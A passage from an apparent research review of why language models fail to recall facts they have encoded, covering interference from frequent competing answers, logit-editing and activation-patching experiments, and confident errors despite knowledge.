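Some recall failures depend on the direction of the question. GPT-5 answers direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and reverse questions for 74%. This resembles the reversal curse, a failure on "A is B" facts that Chughtai and colleagues tried to explain. The disadvantage disappears in multiple-choice form, where nine of the 13 models do better on reverse questions than on direct ones. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that the reversal curse is a recall problem.

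The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model can pick the right option without knowing the fact, as Ye and colleagues found. In the Love and Money example, the reverse question mentions former members of Friends Again, which is also one of the four options, so a model can rule that option out without knowing anything about the bands.

Rewording made no significant difference to how often a model succeeded in any of 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with the finding by Kim and colleagues that many errors go away under some paraphrase, because if a new wording corrects 100 answers and makes 100 others wrong, the success rate stays the same.

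Thinking helps most on questions where recall without it is worst. It raises Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points on rare pages and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. In models trained to think, it recovers 40–65% of the encoded facts that they can't recall without it, compared with 5–20% of the facts they haven't encoded. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason, became more likely to answer correctly some of the time but less likely to do so consistently.

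Facts that pass the encoding test are easier to recover later (40–65% versus 5–20%), which suggests that the test measures something real. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as a sign that thinking mainly helps models retrieve stored facts. But a model that can work out an answer from a Wikipedia passage might also work it out from text it writes itself, so the same difference could arise if the model had inferred some of the "encoded" facts rather than stored them.

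### What the encoding test measures

Passages in the encoding test have a median length of 100 words. The one for the band Love and Money gives the city, the year and the names of three bandmates. A name like Bobby Paterson is hard to guess, so a model that produces it has almost certainly stored something about him. It might have stored a link between Paterson and one of the bandmates, or the wording of the passage itself. The test doesn't show that the weights link Paterson to the band strongly enough for the model to name him in answer to a short question.

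Other answers are easier to infer. The pipeline that built WikiProfile prompted a language model to reject candidates that readers could guess from the passage, such as South Africa after a mention of Johannesburg, and further checks removed about two thirds of the candidates. A better safeguard would be to run the same test on passages about events after a model's training ended. The model could answer those only by inference, so subtracting its success rate on them would give a fairer estimate of how much it has encoded. Calderon and colleagues report no such baseline. Gemma3-1B's score of 14% suggests that the answers aren't obvious from the passages, though a stronger model could infer much more from the same text.

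The definitions also make the test for encoding easier to pass than the test for knowledge, because encoding requires one success out of two and knowledge requires four out of four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, whether or not it saw the passage. If the results were independent, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%. These figures are close to those of the frontier models, even though this model has no special difficulty with recall. Real results for the same fact aren't independent, so the effect must be smaller, but it isn't negligible. GPT-5 fails the full test on 35% of the facts it encodes, but fails the direct questions on only 17%. The 17% is the relevant figure for an error like answering Sydney, which is a wrong answer to a direct question.

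Page views are an imperfect measure of how often a fact appears in training, because they count readers rather than documents, and a famous person's page can contain facts that hardly anyone writes about. Calderon and colleagues expect a direct count to show stronger trends, which is plausible because errors in measuring frequency tend to make its effects look weaker. But a better count could widen the encoding gap as well as the recall gap. Every fact in WikiProfile also comes from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training text, so even a fact from one of its least-read pages may appear in training much more often than one found only in a local newspaper.

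None of these problems overturns the main finding that frontier models often fail to recall rare facts they can produce in a richer context. Tao and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from lists of candidate tokens, where accidental matches could explain much of the result. WikiProfile requires models to give whole answers that are right more often than wrong, which is far harder to do by chance.

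### Is the wrong answer the more frequent one?

Low recall of rare facts doesn't by itself show that competing answers caused the failures. If a model only weakly links Bobby Paterson to the band Love and Money, a short question may not bring up his name even when no other bassist is a serious competitor. The passage would then help by supplying more cues. WikiProfile's results can't distinguish this explanation from interference, because they record whether answers were right but don't analyse the wrong ones.

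Interference makes a further prediction. If strong associations displace weak ones, the wrong answer should often be something that the training text links to the subject more than it links the right answer. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-J 6B, whose training text is public. They took facts about 41 relations and counted the documents that mention the subject together with the right answer, and together with the answer that the model preferred. These are some of the errors they list:

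| Question | Right answer (documents) | GPT-J's answer (documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Where was *La Promesse* created? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |

These look like the Sydney error, but they are selected examples. Over all of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer was the more frequent companion of the subject in 38% of cases. Kang and Choi also grouped the failures by how often the right answer appears in documents about the subject:

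| Subject's documents that mention the right answer | Subject's documents that mention the wrong answer | Failures where the wrong answer is more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| All failures: 46% | 35% | 38% |

The first two columns are averages. Much of the rise from 0% to 95% in the last column is arithmetic, though Kang and Choi take it as evidence that frequent words override rare answers. No wrong answer can be more frequent than the right one when every document about the subject mentions the right one, but almost any familiar name will be more frequent when only 1% of those documents do. The frequency of the wrong answers changes much less, from 42% to 26%, so the last column would rise steeply even if GPT-J's choice of wrong answer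 did not depend on how rare the right one was.

The bottom row is more informative. In 62% of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer was no more frequent than the right one, and on average the right answer appeared in more of the subject's documents. At least by these counts, most of the errors don't fit the simplest form of interference, in which a more frequent wrong answer displaces the right one.

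The counts are crude, though. They cover whole documents, so a long article that mentions Bell Labs at the top and Google at the bottom counts as a link between them. They also ignore the relation between the entities. That may not matter for the attention heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, which promote anything associated with the subject regardless of the question. It does matter if the competing answers all fit the relation, because Nokia could often appear with Bell Labs but seldom as its owner. The counts also rely on matching words, and "La promesse" is ordinary French for "the promise", so many of the 3,420 documents may have nothing to do with the film.

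A baseline would also help interpret the 38% figure, because London, Tokyo and France are common words that appear alongside many subjects. One could pair GPT-J's wrong answers with other subjects of the same kind and count how often they still beat those subjects' right answers. If they did so about 38% of the time, the errors would reflect a general preference for common words.

Frequency is usually a good guide to the right answer, which is one reason models might rely on it. When Kang and Choi limited the choice to plausible answers for each relation and always picked the one that appeared most often with the subject, they got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also followed these counts, although their training text may differ from the text Kang and Choi used.

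Researchers tried to weaken GPT-J's habit of favouring answers that often appear with the subject. They fine-tuned it on a set of facts after removing the half where this overlap was most frequent. The model memorised the rare facts in that set better than when a random half was removed, but it did no better on facts outside the set. This isn't evidence for or against interference, because the competing associations from the original training were still in the weights.

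### Stronger models and default answers

Some later evidence suggests that stronger models are less biased towards frequent answers. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested whether models know the identifiers of concepts in biomedical catalogues. Accuracy rose with the number of web pages that give the name and identifier together. When Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong, their errors were biased towards the identifiers of frequent concepts. GPT-4 showed no such bias in either the Gene Ontology or the ICD-10 list of diseases, and GPT-3.5 showed it only in the Gene Ontology. Identifiers are an unusual kind of fact, but these results are a reason not to assume that more frequent competing answers cause the recall failures of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

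*Beyond Facts* (2025) found that when a question sets several conditions, models often name a well-known subject that doesn't meet all of them, sometimes after acknowledging that the answer may not fit. The paper suggests that the models overgeneralise from common subjects, as in knowledge overshadowing.

A model can also give a default answer instead of the correct one when the default has no particular link to the subject, as with Dubai in the overshadowing experiments. The models that answered "red" to PopQA's colour questions may not have learned any connection between the subject and red. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes a related effect in small models, which learn facts that fit a general pattern, such as that robins can fly, faster than exceptions. Default answers of this kind look like interference, but they don't involve a competing fact about the subject that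 could be weakened.

### Subjects with many associations

Interference also predicts that a fact should be harder to recall when its subject appears in many other contexts, even if the fact itself is just as common. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) offers some support. The researchers trained models of 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what text the models had seen. They then tested 12,468 facts and compared two ways of predicting accuracy. One uses only *P*(*s*, *o*), the share of paragraphs that mention both the subject *s* and the answer *o*. The other is based on mutual information:

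*I*(*s*, *o*) = *P*(*s*, *o*) × log [*P*(*s*, *o*) ÷ (*P*(*s*) *P*(*o*))]

Suppose that, out of a billion paragraphs, 100,000 mention a city and 1,000 of those also mention a company based there. The fraction inside the logarithm is 1,000 if the company appears in 10,000 paragraphs, but only 10 if it appears in a million. With base-10 logarithms, the rarer company's score is 3 and the more common company's is 1, although the fact appears equally often. In the paper's example, a model might recall NVIDIA's headquarters more easily than Apple's because "Apple" appears in so many contexts.

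For the 13-billion-parameter model, mutual information explained 84% of the variation in accuracy (R²), compared with 69% for the simple count. These figures are for accuracy averaged over groups of facts with similar scores. The advantage is smaller for single facts, where using mutual information instead of the count reduced the mean squared error from 0.060 to 0.051.

This would be expected if a subject's other associations compete with the one in question, as in the fan effect. But other explanations fit too. Many mentions of "apple" are about fruit, so part of the difficulty may be working out which Apple the question means. The formula also lowers the score when the answer is a common word, whereas a model generally biased toward common words should give such answers more easily. The study doesn't test the subject's frequency and the answer's frequency separately, or examine which wrong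 answers the models gave.

### Elon Ganor and Elon Musk

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the competing answer is easy to identify. The prompt describes Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur who founded several companies. The model gives "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than "Elon Ganor".

To see how this happens, Bhatia and colleagues apply the logit lens at the answer position in each layer. They then replace words in the prompt and record which of the top-scoring words become less probable. In the final layer, the top words mostly relate to Musk, along with general descriptions such as "technology entrepreneur". The researchers conclude that these descriptions activate associations with Musk, which training has reinforced much more than associations with Ganor.

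The example fits interference well, but a model that had never heard of Ganor could make the same mistake, because Musk is a very good guess for a technology entrepreneur named Elon who has founded several companies. Bhatia and colleagues don't check whether the model can name Ganor in any other context, and their main experiments use models of only 135 million to about a billion parameters. Judging by Gemma3-1B, models of that size encode few facts even about people and things with their own Wikipedia pages.

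Errors also become more common as the final state moves away from words that fit the context, with a reported correlation of −0.86. This is almost inevitable because the final state determines the answer, so the correlation can't show what moved the state there.

To show that Musk caused the error, researchers would have to confirm that the model has encoded Ganor's name and then weaken its associations with Musk, for example by changing the training text. *Rewriting History* (2025) does this for other facts by replacing documents in part of a model's training data and training again from a saved copy of the model. Adding documents that mention a subject together with the right answer raised accuracy on the chosen facts in every case and barely affected others. Documents outside the replaced set also seemed to contribute, so removing every source of an association may be difficult. The same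 method could remove documents about the rival answer but keep those about the correct one, which would test interference far more directly than counting how often the two appear.

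## Weak answer or strong competitor: evidence from inside the network

Retraining a model without a rival association would test for interference directly, but it takes much more compute than editing the model's internal state just before it answers. When a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, a researcher can raise Canberra's score or lower Sydney's and see which change corrects the answer. Ruscio and Thompson made both kinds of edit on about 5,000 failures in 13 models. Raising the correct answer's score usually put it first, but lowering the competitor's score rarely did. Much of this difference follows from how the edits work, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that wrong answers come from weak support for the correct one.

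### Reading the answer midway

Ruscio and Thompson separate two questions about the first token of the correct answer: whether a researcher can decode it from the middle layers (*read*), and whether it ranks first at the end of the network (*write*).

Each model answered 500 PopQA questions, with three worked examples in the prompt. The eight main models come from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families and have 1 to 8 billion parameters. They answered 14–28% of the questions correctly. A question counts as a failure if some other token containing a letter or digit scores higher than the correct one.

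An answer counts as readable if the correct token scores higher than every decoy. The decoys are the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions about the same relation. For a question about a capital, they might be Paris, Lima and Tokyo. Each token's score is its highest in the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. The researchers score the tokens in three ways, with the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens and a trained probe.

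The logit lens recovered the correct token in 23–42% of failures, the tuned lens in 33–43% and the probe in 27–31%. A control probe trained on randomly chosen labels did so in 10–15%, which is about chance, since a random ordering of nine tokens puts the right one first 11% of the time. Some failures therefore contain a trace of the right answer midway through the network.

The trace may be slight, because the decoys are answers to other questions and may not include the competitor that won. A model that links Canberra with Australia in any way could rank it above Paris, Lima and Tokyo without having learned that it is the capital.

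Whether a failure counts as readable also depends a good deal on the method. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three methods flagged 36%, 43% and 30% of failures as readable, but only 13% passed all three tests. If the methods were independent, about 5% would have passed all three, so they do pick up some of the same information.

### Moving one score at a time

The edits act on the final internal state, after the model has rescaled it. Call this state *h*, and let *W_v* be the row of the unembedding matrix for token *v*. The token's logit is the dot product of the two, which splits into two factors:

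*z_v* = *π_v* × ‖*W_v*‖

Here ‖*W_v*‖ is the length of the row, which is the same for every question, and *π_v* is how far the state extends in the row's direction. The answer support is *π_a*, where *a* is the correct token. The selection margin is *M* = *z_a* − *z_b*, where *b* is the strongest competitor.

To raise the answer, Ruscio and Thompson set its support to a target *T*, usually the median support among answers the same model gets right. With *u_a* for the row's direction scaled to length 1, the new state is

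*h*′ = *h* + (*T* − *π_a*) *u_a*

To lower the competitor, they set its support to the median for runners-up in questions the model gets right.

Suppose all rows have length 1, so that support and logit are the same number. Canberra has a logit of 4, Sydney 5 and Melbourne 3, and the typical correct answer has 7. The edit raises Canberra by 3, to 7. If the rows for Canberra and Sydney have a dot product of 0.4, Sydney also rises, by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and Canberra leads Sydney 7 to 6.2. If the dot product were 0.7, Sydney would rise to 7.1 and stay ahead.

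Lowering Sydney has a side effect too, because it also lowers Canberra. If runners-up typically have 3.5, reducing Sydney to that level lowers it by 1.5 and lowers Canberra by 0.6, to 3.4, so Sydney still wins by 0.1.

These are the results for some of the models, as percentages of failures. The first three columns count cases in which the correct first token came out on top, and the last counts complete correct answers:

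| Model | Answer raised | Competitor lowered | Both | Full answer correct, answer raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83.0% | 4.3% | 85.6% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.9% | 7.3% | 90.5% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.0% | 7.6% | 94.9% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.3% | 3.2% | 90.6% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.0% | 1.2% | 67.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 2.7% | 83.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4% | 5.0% | 91.5% | 37.1% |

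Across all eight main models, raising the correct answer put it first in 83–92% of failures, while lowering the competitor did so in 3–8%. Pushing the model's internal state equally far in a random direction corrected at most 0.6% of failures.

In the revised version of the paper, raising the answer corrects 91% of Qwen2.5-3B's failures. In an earlier version, it seemed to have almost no effect on that model, and Ruscio and Thompson concluded that models fall into two groups, some limited by weak answers and others by strong competitors. The revised results no longer show this division. The earlier code had rescaled the final state twice, and the top token computed from that state matched Qwen2.5-3B's real top token only 16% of the time, compared with 98% after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson also changed the prompts, so the coding error may not explain the whole difference.

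### Why raising beats lowering

In the two-city example, raising Canberra by 1 changes the margin by the same amount as lowering Sydney by 1, so something else must cause the large gap between the two edits.

One source is the size of the change. Raising brings the correct answer up to the level of tokens that won. Lowering brings the competitor down to the level of tokens that came second, which may be close to where it already was. In the eight main models, the edit even raised a competitor that started below that level. (For the Qwen3 models, Ruscio and Thompson changed the edit so that it could only lower, and it still corrected no more than 6%.)

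The other candidates also help explain the gap between 3–8% and 83–92%. In the 16 models that Sok and colleagues studied, the correct token ranked second to fifth in only 22% of errors, so even deleting the competitor would correct only a minority of them. The 3–8% figure is therefore less damning than it looks.

The success of the raising edit is limited as evidence because the researcher chooses which token to raise, and the same edit might also work for a wrong answer. In the example, setting Melbourne's support to 7 raises Sydney to 6.6 and puts Melbourne first, though the model hasn't learned that Melbourne is the capital. The random control doesn't address this, because a random direction doesn't favour any particular token. A better control would raise one of the decoys to the same level and count how often it comes first.

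Some existing data suggest that decoys would often win. Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure where the logit lens found signs of the answer with one where it didn't, matching them by margin. Raising the answer corrected 83–97% of the failures without such signs, depending on the model, and 75–87% of those with them. Since the edit works at least as well when the lens finds no sign of the answer, its success reveals little about what the model knows.

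The experiment does support the researchers' narrower claim that if the final state had pointed towards the correct token as strongly as it does in a typical success, the model would usually have started its answer correctly. This doesn't explain why the state pointed there less strongly. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have retrieved it weakly. A rival association may also have pushed the state away from Canberra several layers earlier, in which case the weak support would result from interference.

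### How strong is the typical competitor?

The raising edit still offers a way to sort the failures. If an answer loses even with the support of a typical success, its competitor is unusually strong for that model. A researcher can work out which answers these are before making the edit. The competitor stays ahead exactly when

*e* = *z_b* + (*T* − *π_a*)⟨*u_a*, *W_b*⟩ − *T*‖*W_a*‖

is greater than zero. The first two terms are the competitor's logit after the edit, and the last is the answer's. In the example, *e* is 5 + 1.2 − 7 = −0.8, so Canberra wins.

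By this measure, 7–16% of failures in the eight main models involve a competitor too strong for typical support to beat. Among the Qwen3 models, the figure is 51% in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and 14% in the largest (14 billion). Competitors do matter in the smallest model, where lowering the competitor as well as raising the answer corrects another 20% of all failures.

These shares depend heavily on what level of support counts as typical. In Llama-3.2-1B, raising the answer's support to the lower quartile of successes corrects 32% of failures, raising it to the median corrects 83%, and raising it to the upper quartile corrects 97%. The remaining failures, which one would blame on a strong competitor, are therefore 68%, 17% or 3% of the total. The model sometimes answers correctly at each of these three levels of support. The successes are also a selected group, since an answer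 had to win to be included, so their support is probably higher than that of the facts the model has merely stored.

The paired failures give a more useful clue. The readable ones were harder to correct in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although in three models the difference could be chance. This makes sense if the two kinds of failure reach the same margin in different ways, but it is odd if readable means nearly right. For example, Canberra can lose to Sydney 4 to 5 or 6.5 to 7.5. Setting Canberra's support to 7 adds 3 in the first case, so it wins, but only 0.5 in the second, so Sydney stays ahead.

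In the Qwen3 models, the readable answers had more support than the unreadable answers they were paired with. In Qwen3-4B, the competitor would have stayed ahead after the edit in half of the readable failures, compared with 20% of the unreadable ones. A strong competitor may therefore matter most in readable failures. Ruscio and Thompson don't draw that conclusion because they found no clear difference in the competitors' own support, and because tokens with longer rows get a higher logit from the same support.

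### A right start and a wrong answer

Raising the first token corrected the full answer in only 31–38% of failures in the main models. Some of these successes were nearly automatic, because a one-token answer is complete as soon as the first token is right. But the edit still made a difference. In the Qwen3 models, forcing the reply to begin with a word or number alone corrected 1.5–5% of failures, compared with 21–37% when the researchers also raised the answer.

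Some continuations may go wrong because several names share a first token, as Adam Smith and Adam Levine do. Ruscio and Thompson apply the edit only once, so the model must predict the second token from the first without further support.

Sok and colleagues wrote the correct token at the start of the reply and got results in a similar range for answers that had ranked low. They also found that models can recognise correct beginnings that they rarely find on their own. Neither method can correct errors in practice, because both require knowing the correct answer in advance.

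### The advantage of common words

A competitor may score highly for reasons unrelated to the question. To measure this, Ruscio and Thompson average the final state over all 500 prompts and split each token's logit in two. The baseline *b_v* is the logit that the average state would give the token, and *c_v* is what the particular question adds or takes away. The selection margin splits the same way:

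*M* = (*b_a* − *b_b*) + (*c_a* − *c_b*)

Suppose Canberra's logit of 4 is a baseline of 1 plus 3 from the question, and Sydney's logit of 5 is a baseline of 3 plus 2 from the question. Canberra's margin over Sydney is then −1, made up of −2 from the baselines and +1 from the question, so the question raises Canberra's logit more than Sydney's.

The baseline favoured the competitor in 67–82% of failures in the main models, on average by 1–2 logits. The figure was 64–75% when ordinary Wikipedia text replaced the questions, so the result hardly depends on the choice of prompts.

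These percentages would be high even if the baseline had nothing to do with errors, because the competitor is the highest-scoring of thousands of tokens, and a token with a high baseline is more likely to score highest. When a correct answer wins, its first token probably has a high baseline too. Comparing winners with runners-up on the questions the models got right would show how much of the 67–82% is specific to failures.

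Baseline logits are higher for more common tokens. Their correlation with log frequency is 0.50–0.57, so frequency accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of their variation. To test whether this matters, Ruscio and Thompson computed a frequency direction by summing the unembedding rows, with positive weights for common tokens and negative weights for rare ones. They then removed that direction from the final state.

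This edit corrected 2–5% of failures, compared with 0.5–2% for a random change of the same size. In the Qwen3 models it did no better than the random change. The edit improved the correct token's margin by about 1 logit in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.3 in Mistral-7B, but it also helps every other rare token, and most of those are wrong.

Models have a general preference for common words, but removing it seldom brings out the right answer. This counts against that preference as an explanation for the errors that Kang and Choi listed for GPT-J, such as London for Tim Mitchell's birthplace, though nobody has run the test on that model. It doesn't count against a learned link between particular words, such as Australia and Sydney. Such a link would raise Sydney's logit specifically on questions about Australia, so it would appear in the part of the logit that depends on the question.

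### Where the candidates come from

By the last layer, the contest between Canberra and Sydney is nearly over. Other studies look at how the candidates got there.

In the older account by Chughtai and colleagues, the model adds up support from the subject and from the relation, so wrong answers routinely get some support. They suggest that training allows this because softmax exaggerates differences between logits, so a little support for wrong answers barely raises the training loss if the right answer ends up well ahead.

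Their illustration is a test for whether a number is divisible by 6. The test gives one point if the number is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then subtracts 1.5. A number passes if its score is positive, so 6 passes with 0.5 and 4 fails with −0.5. If the point for divisibility by 3 shrank to 0.4, 6 would score −0.1 and fail, while the score for 4 would stay the same. On this account, a model can get a fact wrong because one contribution is too small, even without an unusual competitor.

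*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that the relation and the entity in a prompt begin to determine the output at different depths. The experiments use activation patching on four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Agarwal copies the state at the last position from a prompt about the language of France into one about its capital, then checks whether the answer changes from Paris to French. A similar swap between prompts about the capitals of France and Japan tests at what depth that state determines the country.

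In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, swapping the relation takes effect from about layer 10 and swapping the country from about layer 20. The gap is 10 to 16 layers in all four models. The country is available much earlier at its own position in the prompt. In early layers, replacing the state there changes the answer 90–100% of the time, while replacing the state at the last position changes it only about 2% of the time.

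So for part of the computation, the last position carries the request for a capital but not yet the country. The model might answer Sydney because it registered the question as one about an important city, or because it registered "capital" correctly and then retrieved the wrong city for Australia. Copying the middle-layer state from a capital question the model gets right, such as the one about France, into the question about Australia could distinguish these cases. If Canberra then became the top answer, the error was in how the model had registered the request. Agarwal used short fill-in-the-blank prompts and didn't set out to study errors, so the share of failures due to each cause is unknown.

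Ravfogel and colleagues trained toy transformers that were too small to store every fact in their training data. Most of the models' errors were of the Sydney kind. In 78–84% of all errors, the model gave a different attribute of the right subject, which would happen less than 1% of the time by chance. The correct attribute typically ranked third out of 4,096. These models retrieve the subject's attributes as a mixture and fail to pick out the requested one.

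Errors in real models are more varied than in toy models, and the correct token often ranks much lower. A toy model that learns only random facts, each equally often, has no rare subjects and no common words to output by default.

### Overlap as a warning sign

If facts interfere because their internal representations overlap, the overlap should predict errors before the model is asked the question. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this on questions that combine two pieces of knowledge, such as the birth year of the person who wrote *1984*. They kept only cases where the model could answer each step separately, so missing facts don't explain the failures.

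They record the model's internal state for each step and measure how similar the directions are. For a set *S* of *n* directions, their score is

CI = max over *i* in *S* of (1/*n*) Σ |cos(*a_i*, *a_j*)|, summed over all *j* ≠ *i*

With two directions, this is half the absolute cosine between them. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 0.5 when they are the same or opposite.

For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the combined questions fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.86 across groups of questions with similar overlap scores. Single questions vary much more than group averages, so the correlation overstates how well the score predicts any one answer. The score also predicted errors in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. In a second task, the researchers compared the state for a fact in English with directions typical of another language. Models made more errors recalling the fact in that language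 when the overlap was greater, except for Chinese in the Qwen model.

This pattern is what we would expect from the associative-memory example, where the trouble comes from cues that aren't quite orthogonal. But Lu and colleagues didn't change the overlap to see whether the errors went away. Overlapping steps may also be about similar subjects, which could cause confusion for other reasons. The study also doesn't cover questions about a single fact, such as Australia's capital, where there is no second step to combine.

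### The same fact in a different format

Sometimes a model gets a fact right in one prompt and wrong in another that differs only in layout, such as "Q:" in place of "Question:". The stored associations are identical in both runs, so if the model names Sydney as Australia's capital only under the second layout, a stronger link between Australia and Sydney can't be the whole explanation.

Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such pairs in each of the main models. They took the last position's state from three quarters of the way through the layers of the successful run, put it into the failing run and ran the remaining layers. The correct token then ranked first in 56–89% of the pairs, compared with 0–12% when the state came from a successful run on a different question. In the Qwen3 models, with 60 pairs each, the correct token ranked first in 67–90% of pairs with the matching state and 0–23%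 with the state from a different question.

Agarwal's results suggest why this works so well. In Llama-3-8B, the state at the last position is already specific to one country by layer 20, and the transfer into the closely related Llama-3.1-8B is at layer 24. By then, the copied state probably contains the answer. The transfer shows that the two runs had diverged by that depth, but not whether the successful layout gave Canberra more support or Sydney less. Comparing the Canberra and Sydney logits in the two runs would answer that.

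Smaller transfers narrow down where the support comes from. Copying only the outputs of the MLPs in the last quarter of the network corrected 50–90% of the pairs, while copying them from a different question corrected at most 10%. Copying only the attention outputs corrected 24–64% and clearly beat the different-question control in only two of the eight models. Replacing the same number of components in the middle of the network corrected 39–74%, so the support doesn't come from the late MLPs alone.

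In another test, the researchers took readable failures and removed the correct token's direction from the layer where the logit lens read it best. The final margin got worse by 1.4–3.5 logits, while removing a random direction of the same size changed it by less than 0.1. The readable trace therefore contributes to the correct answer's final score even when that answer loses. Some of this effect follows from the model's design, because later layers add to the state, so whatever a researcher subtracts midway tends to be missing from the total. Ruscio and Thompson treat the result as provisional because their records may have matched some questions with the wrong layer.

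### Weakening the rival earlier

Lowering Sydney's logit at the output doesn't change the earlier computation that raised it. A more direct test of interference would weaken Sydney before it affects the rest of the computation.

The clearest demonstrations put the competing answer in the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) prompted the small version of GPT-2 with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model had completed all 10,000 facts correctly without the false sentence, but when the sentence was included, it ranked the false answer above the true one 96% of the time.

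Two attention heads attend to the false answer, "Google", and lower its logit instead of raising Apple's. Multiplying these heads' attention to that word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and got similar numbers, but found that the heads suppress copying in general, so they also suppress the right answer when the prompt states it. Their effect varied with the subject matter, especially in the larger model.

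This case differs from the Sydney error in two ways. First, the competing answer is copied from a word in the prompt, and a plain question about Australia contains no such word for the heads to suppress. Second, the researchers had selected facts the model gets right when nothing competes, so the true answer was certain to be a strong candidate. Weakening one competitor can have a large effect under those conditions. In the PopQA failures, nobody had checked that the right answer would win without its competitor.

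*When the Wrong Key Wins* tries something similar with ordinary questions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) identifies words in a question that support the wrong answer and words that support the right one, and neutralises each in turn. The main test uses 91 questions that the model had answered wrongly:

| Words neutralised | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| Those supporting the wrong answer | 52.4% | 44.7% |
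| Random words, matched to the row above | 38.0% | 60.1% |
| Those supporting the right answer | 15.4% | 83.5% |

Neutralising the words behind the wrong answer raised the right answer by 14.5 points, while neutralising matched random words made no difference. The wrong answer fell by 16 points, so nearly all of its loss went to the right answer rather than to other candidates, as expected if the answers interfere with each other. This is better evidence than lowering a logit because the change is made before the model has computed anything.

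Changing the question is not the same as weakening an association, however. The model may link the wrong answer to the subject as strongly as before and just use that link less when answering the altered question. The two answers were also unusually close in probability in these errors. Before any change, they together had 99% of the probability and the right one had 38%, more than the 20% that Yeom and colleagues require for a commitment failure. The result may not hold when the right answer ranks much lower.

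## Why the wrong answer comes with confidence

In the errors at the end of the last section, the right answer still had a 38% probability, so a user who asked a few times would have seen both answers. Other errors can't be noticed this way. A model may name Sydney as Australia's capital in nearly every sample, even if it has encoded Canberra.

### What confidence measures

Researchers measure confidence in several ways. The simplest is the probability of the answer's first token, or the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Another is to sample several replies, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. The result, called semantic entropy, is 0 when all the replies mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more. A reply can also include a statement of certainty, such as "I'm sure it's Sydney". That statement is generated text like the rest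 of the reply, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found such statements unreliable.

None of these measures depends on which answer is true. Suppose the only possible answers are Sydney, with a logit of 7, and Canberra, with a logit of 4. Sydney then has a probability of about 0.95, and ten samples at temperature 1 will all be Sydney about 60% of the time. The semantic entropy is −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05), or about 0.2, compared with 0.69 for an even split. If we swap the two logits, the model is usually right, and the entropy is the same.

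Like the selection margin, confidence also doesn't show whether the competitor is unusually strong or the support for Canberra is very weak.

### Confident errors about known facts

Simhi and colleagues looked for confident errors about facts a model knows, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They first put three worked examples before each question and credited the model with knowing the answer if its greedy reply and all five samples at temperature 0.5 were correct. Then they asked again with a different introduction and only one worked example. One introduction sounds like a child who needs help with a big school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, describes a test in which Alice, the smarter student, asks the questions and Bob only needs to pass. If the greedy reply was now wrong, they counted it as an error despite knowledge.

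The study tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, as well as the larger Gemma-2-27B. To avoid counting rewordings as errors, it excluded 10–45% of the apparent errors, such as replies containing a synonym of the right answer.

They call an error certain if its confidence is above a threshold *T*, the value of *t* that minimises

(number of errors with confidence above *t*) + (number of correct answers with confidence below *t*)

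The confidence threshold was computed on equal numbers of errors and correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of confidence.

A share in that range doesn't by itself point to a special kind of error, because a perfectly calibrated model can produce a similar share. Suppose a model's answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level, and its confidence is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The rule would put the threshold at 0.5, and 25% of the errors would be above it.

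The threshold for the base Mistral model with the child's introduction was near 0.5, which is also low for calling an answer certain. The evidence from the instruction-tuned Mistral is better, because about 20% of its errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. This fits the sharpening effect of instruction tuning.

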